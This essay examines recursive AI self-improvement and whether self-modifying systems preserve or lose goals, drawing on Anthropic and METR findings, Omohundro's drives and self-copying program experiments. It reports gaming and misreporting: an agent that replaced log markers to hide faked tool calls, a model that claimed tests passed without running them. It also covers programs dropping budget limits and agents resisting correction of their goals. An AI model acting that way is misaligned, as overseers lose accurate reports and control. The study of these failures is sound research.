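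The evidence that would best settle these doubts is secret, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says Anthropic made them because a precise account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster too.

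So outsiders have to trust METR more than they would like, but they have some reason to. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration.

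That report mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore mostly a forecast by people who can see the redacted evidence, and it does not confirm that existing models have already sped up research that much.

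### Can an AI system improve a model's training?

Company-wide figures mix many kinds of work. Experiments in which an AI system runs the training research itself are easier to interpret, though they are small.

A system called A-Evolve-Training had to improve a language model with 30 billion weights. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the system tested different training techniques and used the results to change its approach to the next experiments. After four rounds, the model's benchmark performance had risen modestly.

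The process was recursive, because the system revised its own way of doing research as well as the model, but it ran for only four rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80, and even then the benefit of self-editing was uncertain. Training rounds are expensive, so experiments of this kind will probably stay short unless the models are small.

In a longer search with a narrower aim, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*, Sonnet spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 ideas and settled on a training method that used about 2,400 examples. This brought the early Opus much closer to the finished version that Anthropic's staff had produced.

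Here a weaker model improved a stronger one, which some sceptics have thought impossible. Like human researchers, it could do this without understanding the stronger model's weights. But matching a result that people have already achieved is easier than going beyond it, because everyone knows the target can be reached.

In another Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, a group of Claude agents outperformed human researchers. They had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all of their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But their method did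 not transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. This problem is common in AI research and limits how much a laboratory can learn from cheap experiments.

### Is any of this self-modification?

Self-modification in the strict sense requires a system to choose changes to its own program, and Claude's work on training code only partly fits.

People still choose the targets. They decided that Opus 4.8 should behave better and that weak supervision was a problem worth solving, and they wrote the scoring rules. Within those limits, the models chose their own methods and often every edit. The agents in the scaffold experiments had about as much freedom, and people set the scoring rules there too.

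AI is taking over approval more gradually. At Anthropic, Claude also reviews each proposed change to the codebase for faults. The company says human review has become a bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. One monitoring program checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, while a second sent about 50 cases a week to people. Staff can still refuse to train or release a model, but they do not see most of the steps that lead to it.

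The clearest difference from self-modification is that the model writing the training code does not change. When Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8, Sonnet's weights stayed the same. Even when a model helps train its direct successor, the old version can keep running alongside the new one. The successor's weights come from gradient descent on data and scores that people and models prepared together. In the scaffold experiments, by contrast, each new agent had its parent's weights and most of its parent's code, so it was much more natural to call it the same system.

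We could also define the system as all of Anthropic, including its staff, its computers and every version of Claude. That system is certainly improving itself, but so is any company that makes its own tools, so we learn nothing about AI by calling this self-improvement.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to this in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, and argues that the recent gains come mainly from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Coding problems are among these, but progress on them does not show that models are getting better at the other things they would need to do to design their successors. Many copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

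As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the people who wrote the papers graded the agents' research. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question and at noticing when an approach had failed. This fits Epoch AI's findings about its own work. The experiment is evidence that current models couldn't run a research programme alone, but they could still speed one up.

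Anthropic has answered this kind of objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, the company says, each researcher could direct far more work, which implies "compounding acceleration". The first half of the argument is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because the work left to people still limits the overall gain. If choosing problems is 5% of the work, research can go at most 20 times faster until AI takes over some of that 5%.

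Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI building better AI by itself "nonsense". He told Live Science that computer systems have improved themselves through feedback for decades, and that a truly recursive one would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. That is about the right standard for complete independence, but partial independence can still matter. Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled in speed without any faster growth in training compute. But Claude did not supply that compute, and an AI system that had to build its own chips would be very far behind.

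In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, John Thickstun of Cornell University says people have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next, so a kind of recursive self-improvement is nothing new. Attempts to have AI train better AI on its own have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, replies that what matters is how much of the development cycle AI performs. AI works much faster than people, so the cycle speeds up as people do less of it.

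Both are right, and they do not really disagree about the facts. Someone who wants to know how fast AI will improve does not need to distinguish between Claude changing itself and Claude building something else. But the distinction matters a great deal to the forecast that systems acquire goals by rewriting their own code, because most of this activity is not a system rewriting itself. If a successor has a goal that its predecessor lacked, the most likely cause is its training.

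### How Christiano's predictions turned out

In 2022, Christiano argued that AI would take over AI research gradually, and he also made some predictions that can now be roughly checked.

He expected AI to do ordinary research by trial and error under human oversight, which is a good description of how Sonnet 5 worked through more than 50 ideas in 60 hours toward a target that people had chosen. He also expected the most impressive results to come from large laboratories with huge computing budgets, and they have. His prediction that AI would rely heavily on imitating people was less accurate, because much of the recent improvement comes from practice on problems with checkable answers, where models can find methods that nobody showed them.

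Christiano thought that improvements made by AI would be ordinary research results, which other companies could use. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions supports this, since it would have no reason to hide the results if they worked only for Claude. But the redactions also show that a company may choose not to share what it finds.

He also predicted that progress would follow fairly smooth trends, without odd behaviour near a critical threshold. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in about a year, which extrapolating the earlier trend would not have predicted. But the trend steepened rather than jumped, and METR observed people working faster with AI assistance well before AI could do the work alone.

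His boldest prediction was that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about $1 trillion.

Anthropic is close to meeting the condition. On METR's central figures, AI has raised the company's pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to about 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. We don't know whether this is true of other companies.

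The value is harder to measure, so revenue is a starting point. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That figure excludes Google and the Chinese companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading companies' revenue, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If revenue continued to grow fourfold a year, $100 billion in July 2026 would become $200 billion by January 2027.

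But revenue can understate or overstate the value AI produces. A customer who pays $20 for work worth $100 adds only $20 to the total, and many of the more than a billion people who use AI pay nothing. Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below value than above it because competition from free and cheap models is so fierce. On the other hand, companies also pay for experiments that produce nothing of value, and money spent on using AI to develop more AI should not count because Christiano was talking about other fields.

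If AI's work is worth at least two or three times what customers pay for it, that work was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year when Anthropic's pace approached double, and Christiano's minimum was right. For his median of $1 trillion to be right, the work would have to be worth about ten times the revenue of the two largest companies. A ratio that high could be true for a student who gets free tutoring, but it is hard to believe for a company that pays full price for every task.

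## Would a system that rewrites itself keep its goals, lose them or gain new ones?

An AI system could improve its own code for years and still pursue exactly what its designers asked for. Anyone who predicts that systems will acquire goals by rewriting themselves therefore also has to explain how rewriting would affect their goals. The best-known theory on the subject instead predicts that a system able to change its own goals will usually protect them.

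### Does self-modification need a goal first?

A system that chooses its own changes needs some way to rank them as better or worse. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that an agent with no awareness of goals would not know in what respect to improve itself. Goals therefore seem to come before purposeful self-modification, and it is hard to see how that process could produce them. Turchin's account of seed AI also puts goals first.

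This circularity is a serious problem for the simplest version of the forecast, in which a program with no goals acquires some by editing itself. But it shows only that the first edit requires some standard. That standard can be a score that an outside program computes, as in most of the scaffold experiments. The system could still develop new goals later, by deriving them from the objective it was given, by accident, or through selection among many versions.

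Derivation is the easiest of these to explain. An agent told to fix software needs working tools and enough memory, so it may pursue both even though nobody mentioned them. Such instrumental goals should disappear when they stop serving the task, but self-modification could make them persist. Suppose an agent runs out of memory during a long job and adds a line to its permanent instructions telling it to reserve as much memory as possible. Its descendants inherit the line without the reason for it. They may go on reserving memory for jobs that need hardly any, and look for another way to get it when someone blocks the usual one. Judged by their behaviour, getting memory would have become a final goal rather than a means to finish the job.

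An edit could also change the objective by accident. Suppose 200 lines of a 100,000-line system encode its objective, and each edit changes one line at random. A single edit has a 0.2% chance of changing the objective, but the chance that at least one of 500 edits does so is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most such damage would make the system worse at its job without making it good at a different one. The exceptions are small changes that reverse the objective, such as a deleted "not" or a flipped minus sign, because a system can be just as competent at minimising a score as at maximising it.

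Selection can produce goals even if neither the process nor the things it acts on have a purpose at the start. Natural selection gave animals goals without having any itself. Suppose 1% of a population of self-editing agents habitually save extra copies of themselves, which gives them 10% more offspring per generation than the others. They will be the majority after about 50 generations, although no agent intended it. The habit would count as a goal only if the agents found other ways to save copies when the usual way stopped working.

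### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the standard argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He started with a system that already has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it. Such a system has a reason to improve itself, because it has to make an improvement only once to benefit from it every time it acts afterwards.

The system also has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro's example is an agent that values books. If it let someone change it into an agent that enjoys burning books, its future self would destroy the books it now values. That outcome is terrible by its present values, so it should refuse the change.

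Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless something counteracted them. He allowed for exceptions. For example, if other agents can inspect a system's code, the system might benefit from adopting a goal that changes how they treat it.

If he is right, a system with full access to its own code will be willing to rewrite almost everything except its final goal. It will also acquire instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. His argument therefore supports the forecast if "goals" includes instrumental ones, but is evidence against it if the word means only final goals.

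*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the drive to preserve a goal works only if the agent can anticipate the effects of a self-modification and judges them by its current goal. An agent doesn't automatically do either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational action, explains that traditional models treat an agent as separate from its environment, so it never has to reason about its own parts. A real program has parts that can change and may work against each other.

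Systems below human level have some of this foresight. Language models can explain in general terms why changing a goal would undermine the original one. They are much worse at predicting what a particular edit will do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, barely half of the edits left an agent that could still edit code.

An objective may be easier to protect if it is a paragraph of plain English that the agent can leave alone. But part of what steers a language-model agent is in its weights, which it can't read, and more may be spread across prompts, stored notes and scoring code. If the agent doesn't know where its objective is, it can't be sure that rewriting its own code will leave the objective intact.

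### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model in which every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also selects a new *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) or a new *utility function* (the score it tries to maximise) for the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1.

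They compared agents that differ only in how they value the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that its modified self will choose the later actions.

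Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Some made-up numbers show how the three agents would respond. Suppose that the agent plays one game per step, a win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, it wins 60% of its games, and γ = 0.9. If it keeps its goal, it expects

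0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6.

After the rewrite, the system would rate every move equally, so suppose it would play at random and win 1% of its games. It can still play the current game properly while it types the command that makes the rewrite.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rewrites its goal |
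| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 10) = 0.69 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts every future game as a success because its rewritten self will count it as one. The ignorant agent rates rewriting itself and staying the same equally, so it might make the rewrite by chance and then play terribly. Only the realistic agent predicts that it would win fewer games after the rewrite.

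Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the trivial utility function is always optimal because it gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever modification it chooses. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually come up. The proof is by induction. Choosing a successor that would do worse after some outcome would have a lower value than keeping the old policy, so it could not be optimal.

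The hedonistic agent's behaviour after the rewrite depends on details that Everitt and colleagues leave open. If its new utility function also assigns maximum utility to being switched off, the agent has lost its goal. If being switched off means no more utility, the agent might care only about survival and resist anyone who tried to restore the old function. Rewriting would then produce a dangerous goal that no designer set. The circularity problem does not arise here, because the agent starts with an ordinary goal.

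The result for realistic agents is reassuring but depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and it already plays as well as possible, so it has no need to improve. A system below human level would have to take risks. Suppose the chess agent finds an edit that would raise its win rate from 60% to 70%, but has a 5% chance of wiping out its objective. The edit is worth

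0.6 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 6.6,

which beats 6, so the realistic agent accepts it. Three more edits with the same gain and the same risk would also be worth making. The agent would then win every game if its objective survived, but there is a 19% chance that it would not have survived. A system can therefore value its goal, reason correctly at every step and still stand a fair chance of losing it.

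A system that preserves its goal can still behave badly. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers set the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its values gradually might rewrite itself to stop learning. Their theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because this changes only the information that goes into the utility function.

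Today's language-model agents don't calculate these values explicitly, but the loop around them can have a similar effect. If a fixed outside program scores every new version, the versions that survive are those that score best on the original objective, even if no agent has foresight. But if the agents can edit the scoring code, and the edited code is used to judge later versions, the loop behaves like the hedonistic agent. For example, one EURISKO heuristic got credit for other heuristics' discoveries because it could affect the scores.

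### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question whether rational agents have any general reason to preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they distinguish between choosing suitable means to one's goals and choosing goals for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies only on the first kind of rationality. An agent that drops a goal doesn't violate that kind, because it no longer has a goal that requires any means. Someone who loses interest in learning the piano isn't irrational when they stop practising.

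A natural reply is that the agent acts before its goal changes. If the chess agent schedules a rewrite for midnight, it makes winning less likely while winning is still its goal, like someone who takes a sleeping pill an hour before an exam they want to pass. The timing problem is more convincing for goals that lapse than for changes an agent makes by a deliberate act, such as editing code. Southan, Ward and Semler's defenders could answer that an agent that freely schedules such a rewrite must already have given up the goal. That may be true of some agents, but not of one that schedules the rewrite by mistake.

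The philosophers' argument is compatible with the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues built the conclusion into their realistic agent. That agent chooses every action, including changes to itself, by its present utility function, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". An agent designed this way will protect its goal, but one that merely takes sensible means to whatever it is currently doing might not. A coding agent, for instance, normally switches tasks without resisting when its user asks for something else, which would be strange for a realistic agent whose utility function covered only the first task. So we can't tell from theory alone whether an AI system will defend its goals, because that also depends on how its designers built and trained it.

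### Would it test the change on a copy?

In a 2018 online discussion about whether a self-improving AI would have to get its changes right the first time, one participant thought it wouldn't. They expected self-modification to emerge in an AI that could already reason about most things and understood how its own parts fitted together. Such an AI would realise that a change might damage its ability to fix problems, so it would first try the change on a copy of itself and run the copy through a range of tests.

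The optimist also thought that mistakes would usually make a system less capable without changing its aim. One example was OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2 well even though a bug temporarily penalised its players for reaching level 25.

Another participant, the pessimist, suspected that serious bugs often do little harm only because a second bug cancels them out. If a program has two sign errors, for example, fixing just one makes it pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted. The optimist replied that anyone would notice this immediately and undo the fix.

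They disagreed mainly about the order in which abilities would appear. The pessimist thought that a system might need a complicated theory to reason correctly about modifying itself, and that it would be able to modify itself before it realised this. It might believe that an edit affected only its actions, and count on its future self to correct any bad results. But if the edit also changed its values, its future self would see nothing to correct. Each change might look worthwhile even if the policy of making such changes was disastrous. The optimist agreed that this question was central, but thought the pessimist was imagining an AI much less sensible than a person.

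The scaffold experiments partly support both the optimist and the pessimist. Testing changes on copies takes few resources and works well, as the optimist expected. But agents were rewriting their own code before they could reliably foresee the results, which is closer to the order of abilities the pessimist expected. Researchers, not the agents, decided to keep an archive and test every new version.

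The tests also mainly measured ability. A set of programming problems will probably reveal an edit that makes an agent worse at programming. But an edit that makes the agent pursue a different goal in situations the tests don't cover could pass with a perfect score. To catch it, a system would have to test what the edited copy tries to achieve in many different situations and judge the results by the old version's standard.

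Even good tests let some errors through, and the errors can add up. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of at least one corruption in a million changes is about 63%. A participant in an earlier discussion pointed out that the risk per change doesn't have to be zero if it falls quickly enough. If the chance of failure is 1% for the first change, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total stays below 2% however many changes follow. This could happen if each version were much better than the last at checking its successor. But a version whose standard had already changed would check for the wrong thing, however skilled it was.

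### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Omohundro's two drives can conflict. A system that wants to protect its goal has a reason to avoid any improvement that might change the goal, and Salib argues that this will usually stop it from improving itself. (Salib talks about AI systems having fears and reasons, but only as shorthand for how they would act.)

Salib's argument starts with an AI trained to make paper clips. During training it gets rewards for bending metal into the right shape, so it may come to pursue bending for its own sake. Suppose it then trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster and comes to pursue casting. It makes more paper clips, but it is a disaster for the first AI's goal because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

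Copying the first AI's objective into its successor wouldn't preserve the first AI's goal, since its real goal differs from that objective. The real goal is spread over billions of weights, and neither people nor the AI knows how to extract it. Making exact copies of the whole system wouldn't necessarily work either. If each copy's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, the copies would compete. Salib concludes that an AI would find aligning its successor about as hard as people find aligning AI.

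Whether a system would hold back from improving itself also depends on when it understands the danger. Salib thinks this understanding is the easiest of the relevant abilities to acquire, because a system only needs to know that it has goals and realise that a better version might have different ones. Improving itself takes the same understanding plus skill in AI research, and aligning the improved version is harder still. If the abilities emerge in that order, AI systems should want to stop at roughly human level until they have solved alignment. This is nearly the opposite of the usual forecast, in which self-improvement takes off at that point.

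So far there is little sign of such reluctance. By Salib's account, GPT-4 could explain the risk one AI might pose to another, yet later and more capable models have done a great deal of work on their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more powerful model when Anthropic asked it to. Salib could reply that people direct this work, that the models are still below human level, and that the prediction applies only if the AI systems get their way. These points are true, but they also mean that the prediction hasn't had a real test. Current models may also show little reluctance because they have no lasting goals that a successor would threaten.

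The chess example also weakens the argument. If an improvement would make a system ten times as effective, and losing its goal would be no worse than achieving nothing, the improvement is worth the risk whenever the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving. Salib's conclusion is better supported if a successor with a different goal would do active harm, for example by dismantling the metal-bending machines.

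The argument applies least to changes in the scaffold. Salib is mainly concerned with retraining, which changes the weights and any goals that training has produced. A cautious system might therefore refuse to retrain itself but still edit its tools.

### Do tools turn into agents?

The arguments so far begin with a system that has a goal. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* considers a system that starts as a tool, which answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. Some people had proposed building only tools to keep AI safe. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools, partly because customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job, and partly because agents would be better at thinking.

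The second reason is that no system has time to compute everything, so it does better if it can choose what to compute. It might choose which part of an image to examine, how long to spend on a problem, which examples to learn from or, in the case of self-modification, how to design the next version of its network. Each choice is an action that affects later results, so a tool that controls its own computation is already an agent, at least towards itself. Developers can train it to make these choices well using the same methods that teach a system to act in the world.

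The argument has held up well as a prediction about products. Companies that once sold chatbots now sell coding agents, and models learn in training to decide how long to work on a problem before answering. The argument explains less about where goals come from. A chess program that decides which lines of play to examine is controlling its own computation, but it does this to choose a better move and doesn't try to acquire a second computer. Such control produces instrumental goals, but in a chess program those goals concern only the program's own computation.

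An agent that can run commands can get more computing power by starting extra processes, stopping other people's jobs or renting a server, all with the same tools it uses for the rest of its work. Managing its own thinking and acquiring resources in the outside world are then no longer separate activities. If being rewarded for managing its thinking well makes an agent seek computing power even when it has no use for it, the agent would have a new final goal, but one that came from training and not from edits to its own code.

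## What have self-modifying systems done to their objectives?

When a self-modifying system starts doing something its designers didn't want, it may have developed a new goal. A simpler explanation is that the behaviour raised the system's score, so the process that selects the best versions kept it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing whether the behaviour persists when the scoring changes, and whether the system pursues the same outcome in new settings.

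Suppose an agent's score is the share of tests its code passes, and it starts deleting the tests it fails. Researchers could start counting each deleted test as a failure. If the agent then stops deleting tests, it was deleting them only to raise its score. If it continues even though this lowers its score, it might have a new goal, but a leftover line of code could also keep deleting tests without serving any goal. Better evidence would come from a project where the agent can't delete files. An agent whose goal was to get rid of tests would look for another way, such as disabling them.

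### Programs that copy themselves

The simplest self-modifying systems have no intelligence and no score to maximize. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer that held a population of short programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote the first program himself and designed it to copy itself. Its descendants mutated randomly and competed for processor time and memory. Some became parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce.

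Since Ray supplied the ability to copy, Tierra can't show whether self-modification would produce it. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code instead. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters. Their programming language had ten instructions, and a program could overwrite its own code while it ran. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as a single string, cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup, without scoring any program.

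In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One was a loop that copied a character, then moved its reading position one step to the right and its writing position one step to the left. This wrote the program backwards over its partner, but the program was a palindrome, so the copy was identical. Each copy could then overwrite other programs. If the number of copies doubled every round, they would fill the soup in 17 rounds.

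Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. Runs without random mutations produced copying programs about as often as runs with mutations. The copying programs were also rarely present from the start, since they took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens this conclusion. It introduced a way to detect the first self-copying program before it spread. The soup produced one after about 5 million programs on average. Generating completely random programs took 29 million, but generating random programs in which about half the characters were instructions took only 450,000. Self-modification was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but it was essential for their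 spread, because programs that never interact can't overwrite each other.

Whether self-copying programs emerge also depends on the programming language. In one language, a program one character long could copy itself, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In another, the shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 characters long, and none emerged on its own.

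A single self-copying program does not adjust its behaviour to get itself copied, although replication looks like a goal because self-copying programs end up filling almost all of a soup of random code. If the computer disabled the copy instruction, the program would keep running the same loop without effect and would not switch to another method.

It is harder to say whether the soup as a whole has a goal. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled every interaction that involved copying, programs able to copy themselves still appeared, though much more slowly, because programs could still change characters by addition and subtraction. Reaching the same result by a different route is usually a sign of a goal, but nothing in the soup responded to the obstacle. Programs kept altering themselves and each other, and some happened to become able to copy themselves. With copying blocked, these programs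 could not take over the soup. Calling replication the soup's goal conveniently describes what survives, but it would not help predict what a particular program will do next.

### Agents that gamed their scores

Agents built on language models usually have a score, and some have raised it without doing what it was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*, and observed it when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that in long sessions the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and made up the result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

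To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task, one for having no faked calls in its log and one for using real tools throughout. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 through genuine improvements, such as better records of tool use and code that removed faked results from the model's text.

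Another agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect faked calls. The agent had not fixed the underlying fault.

The agent may have broken the check by accident. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and a comment in the new code describes the edit as a change to a "structured format". A careless edit that broke the check would have received the same perfect score. However, they found that objective hacking was more common when the agents could read the checking functions, which suggests that agents sometimes used what they knew about the score to raise it. Even then, the agents would have been pursuing the score they were given rather than a new goal.

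Zhang and colleagues did not change the check to see whether the behaviour persisted. They could have recorded tool calls in a separate program that the agents couldn't edit, and continued the run. If the agents had started tampering with the new records too, they would have been steering towards a high score by whatever means worked. If they had kept removing markers that no longer affected the score, removing markers might have become a goal, or the code for it might just have been left over from earlier. Zhang and colleagues did test finished agents from their main experiments on other benchmarks and with other models, but only to measure programming ability.

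Selection explains more of what happened in the STOP experiments. The first improver that Zelikman and colleagues wrote contained limits on how often it could call the language model and the scoring function. The model often left out these limits when it rewrote the code, with "simplification" as the stated reason. When nothing enforced the limits, most programs obeyed them at first, but the programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. One program tried to create a new connection to the language model with a higher limit.

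A self-modifying system can quickly lose a limit on its budget, even if rewrites rarely drop the limit by accident and no version steers towards a bigger budget. Suppose that each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing the limit, that the improver picks the best of eight rewrites each round, and that a version without the limit always beats one with it. The chance that the limit is gone after one round is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. After three rounds it is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

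One of the generated programs also received an accuracy score of more than 1,000%, because it returned its predictions in an unexpected format. The scoring code was meant to compare each prediction with the corresponding correct answer. If a program returns 25 predictions as a column instead of a row, the code compares every prediction with every answer, making 625 comparisons. About half of them match even if the predictions are random guesses. The code then divides the roughly 312 matches by 25 and reports an accuracy of about 1,250%.

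Fewer than 1% of the rewrites the models proposed removed a safety restriction. Zelikman and colleagues tried one of the better improvers on new tasks, but measured only its performance, not whether it kept breaking limits. Their results are therefore good evidence that self-editing systems exploit flawed scores, but they provide little evidence about whether such systems acquire goals.

### What happens without a score?

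Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, removed the outside score and let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft new versions, test them in conversations, choose which to adopt and stop at any time. In a third of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model that it had no assigned goal. In the rest, Stroganov told it to make itself either happier or better, and left it to decide what that meant.

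The values stated in the prompts changed little, even though new goals seemed to have a good opportunity to appear, since no score guided the rewriting. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models and persisted through a run in which GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about 100 times.

The models differed much more in when they stopped. Two Claude models stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs, often after one to three versions, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine. GPT-4o more likely kept going because it could not identify useless changes than because it had acquired a goal of rewriting itself. It rejected only 3.6% of its drafts, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5, and many of its edits only swapped one adjective for another.

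The instructions did change in Stroganov's experiment, and the stated values persisted. However, the models seem to have already had these values, so the result is evidence that self-editing preserves values, not that it creates them. The result also covers only what the prompts say. A model could write that it values honesty and still deceive people, and Stroganov did not test how the models behaved in other work.

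### Which part of the agent changed?

Other researchers have measured behaviour directly, by testing whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call harmful changes of this kind *misevolution*. They separated the effects of changing four parts of an agent:

| Part | How it changed | What the test measured | Result |
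|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A coding agent saved lessons from three rounds of software tasks | Refusals of requests for harmful code | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | An automated search rewrote the code that organises the agent's steps | Refusals of requests for harmful code | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one | Unsafe handling of the second task | 65.5% on average across eight models |
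| Weights | Models trained on tasks they had invented | Safe answers or refusals | Fell in every model |

Only the workflow and tool experiments involved changes to code. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes tool-creating agents, which work directly on executable code, from agents that change only their memory or weights.

The change in workflow had a large effect simply because the final workflow asked the model for three separate answers and then combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed one. Refusals contain little detail, so the workflow would usually refuse only if all three answers were refusals. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the chance that all three are refusals is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This is close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured.

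The calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every request is equally likely to be refused, but it shows that editing the scaffold can make an agent much less safe without giving it a new goal. Adding a safety instruction to the step that combined the answers raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

The unsafe tools look like careless programming. In one test, an agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and might write a tool to do it. It then received an archive that could contain a file name designed to overwrite part of the operating system. An agent that reused its tool without checking the file names would cause damage without aiming to. The 65.5% also doesn't measure a fall from an earlier level, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the agents' changes to themselves.

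Memory produced the clearest change in what agents were trying to do. Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings earlier actions had received. In more than 60% of new cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that resembled past successes but harmed the people they were supposed to help. In one example, the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Without memory, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases.

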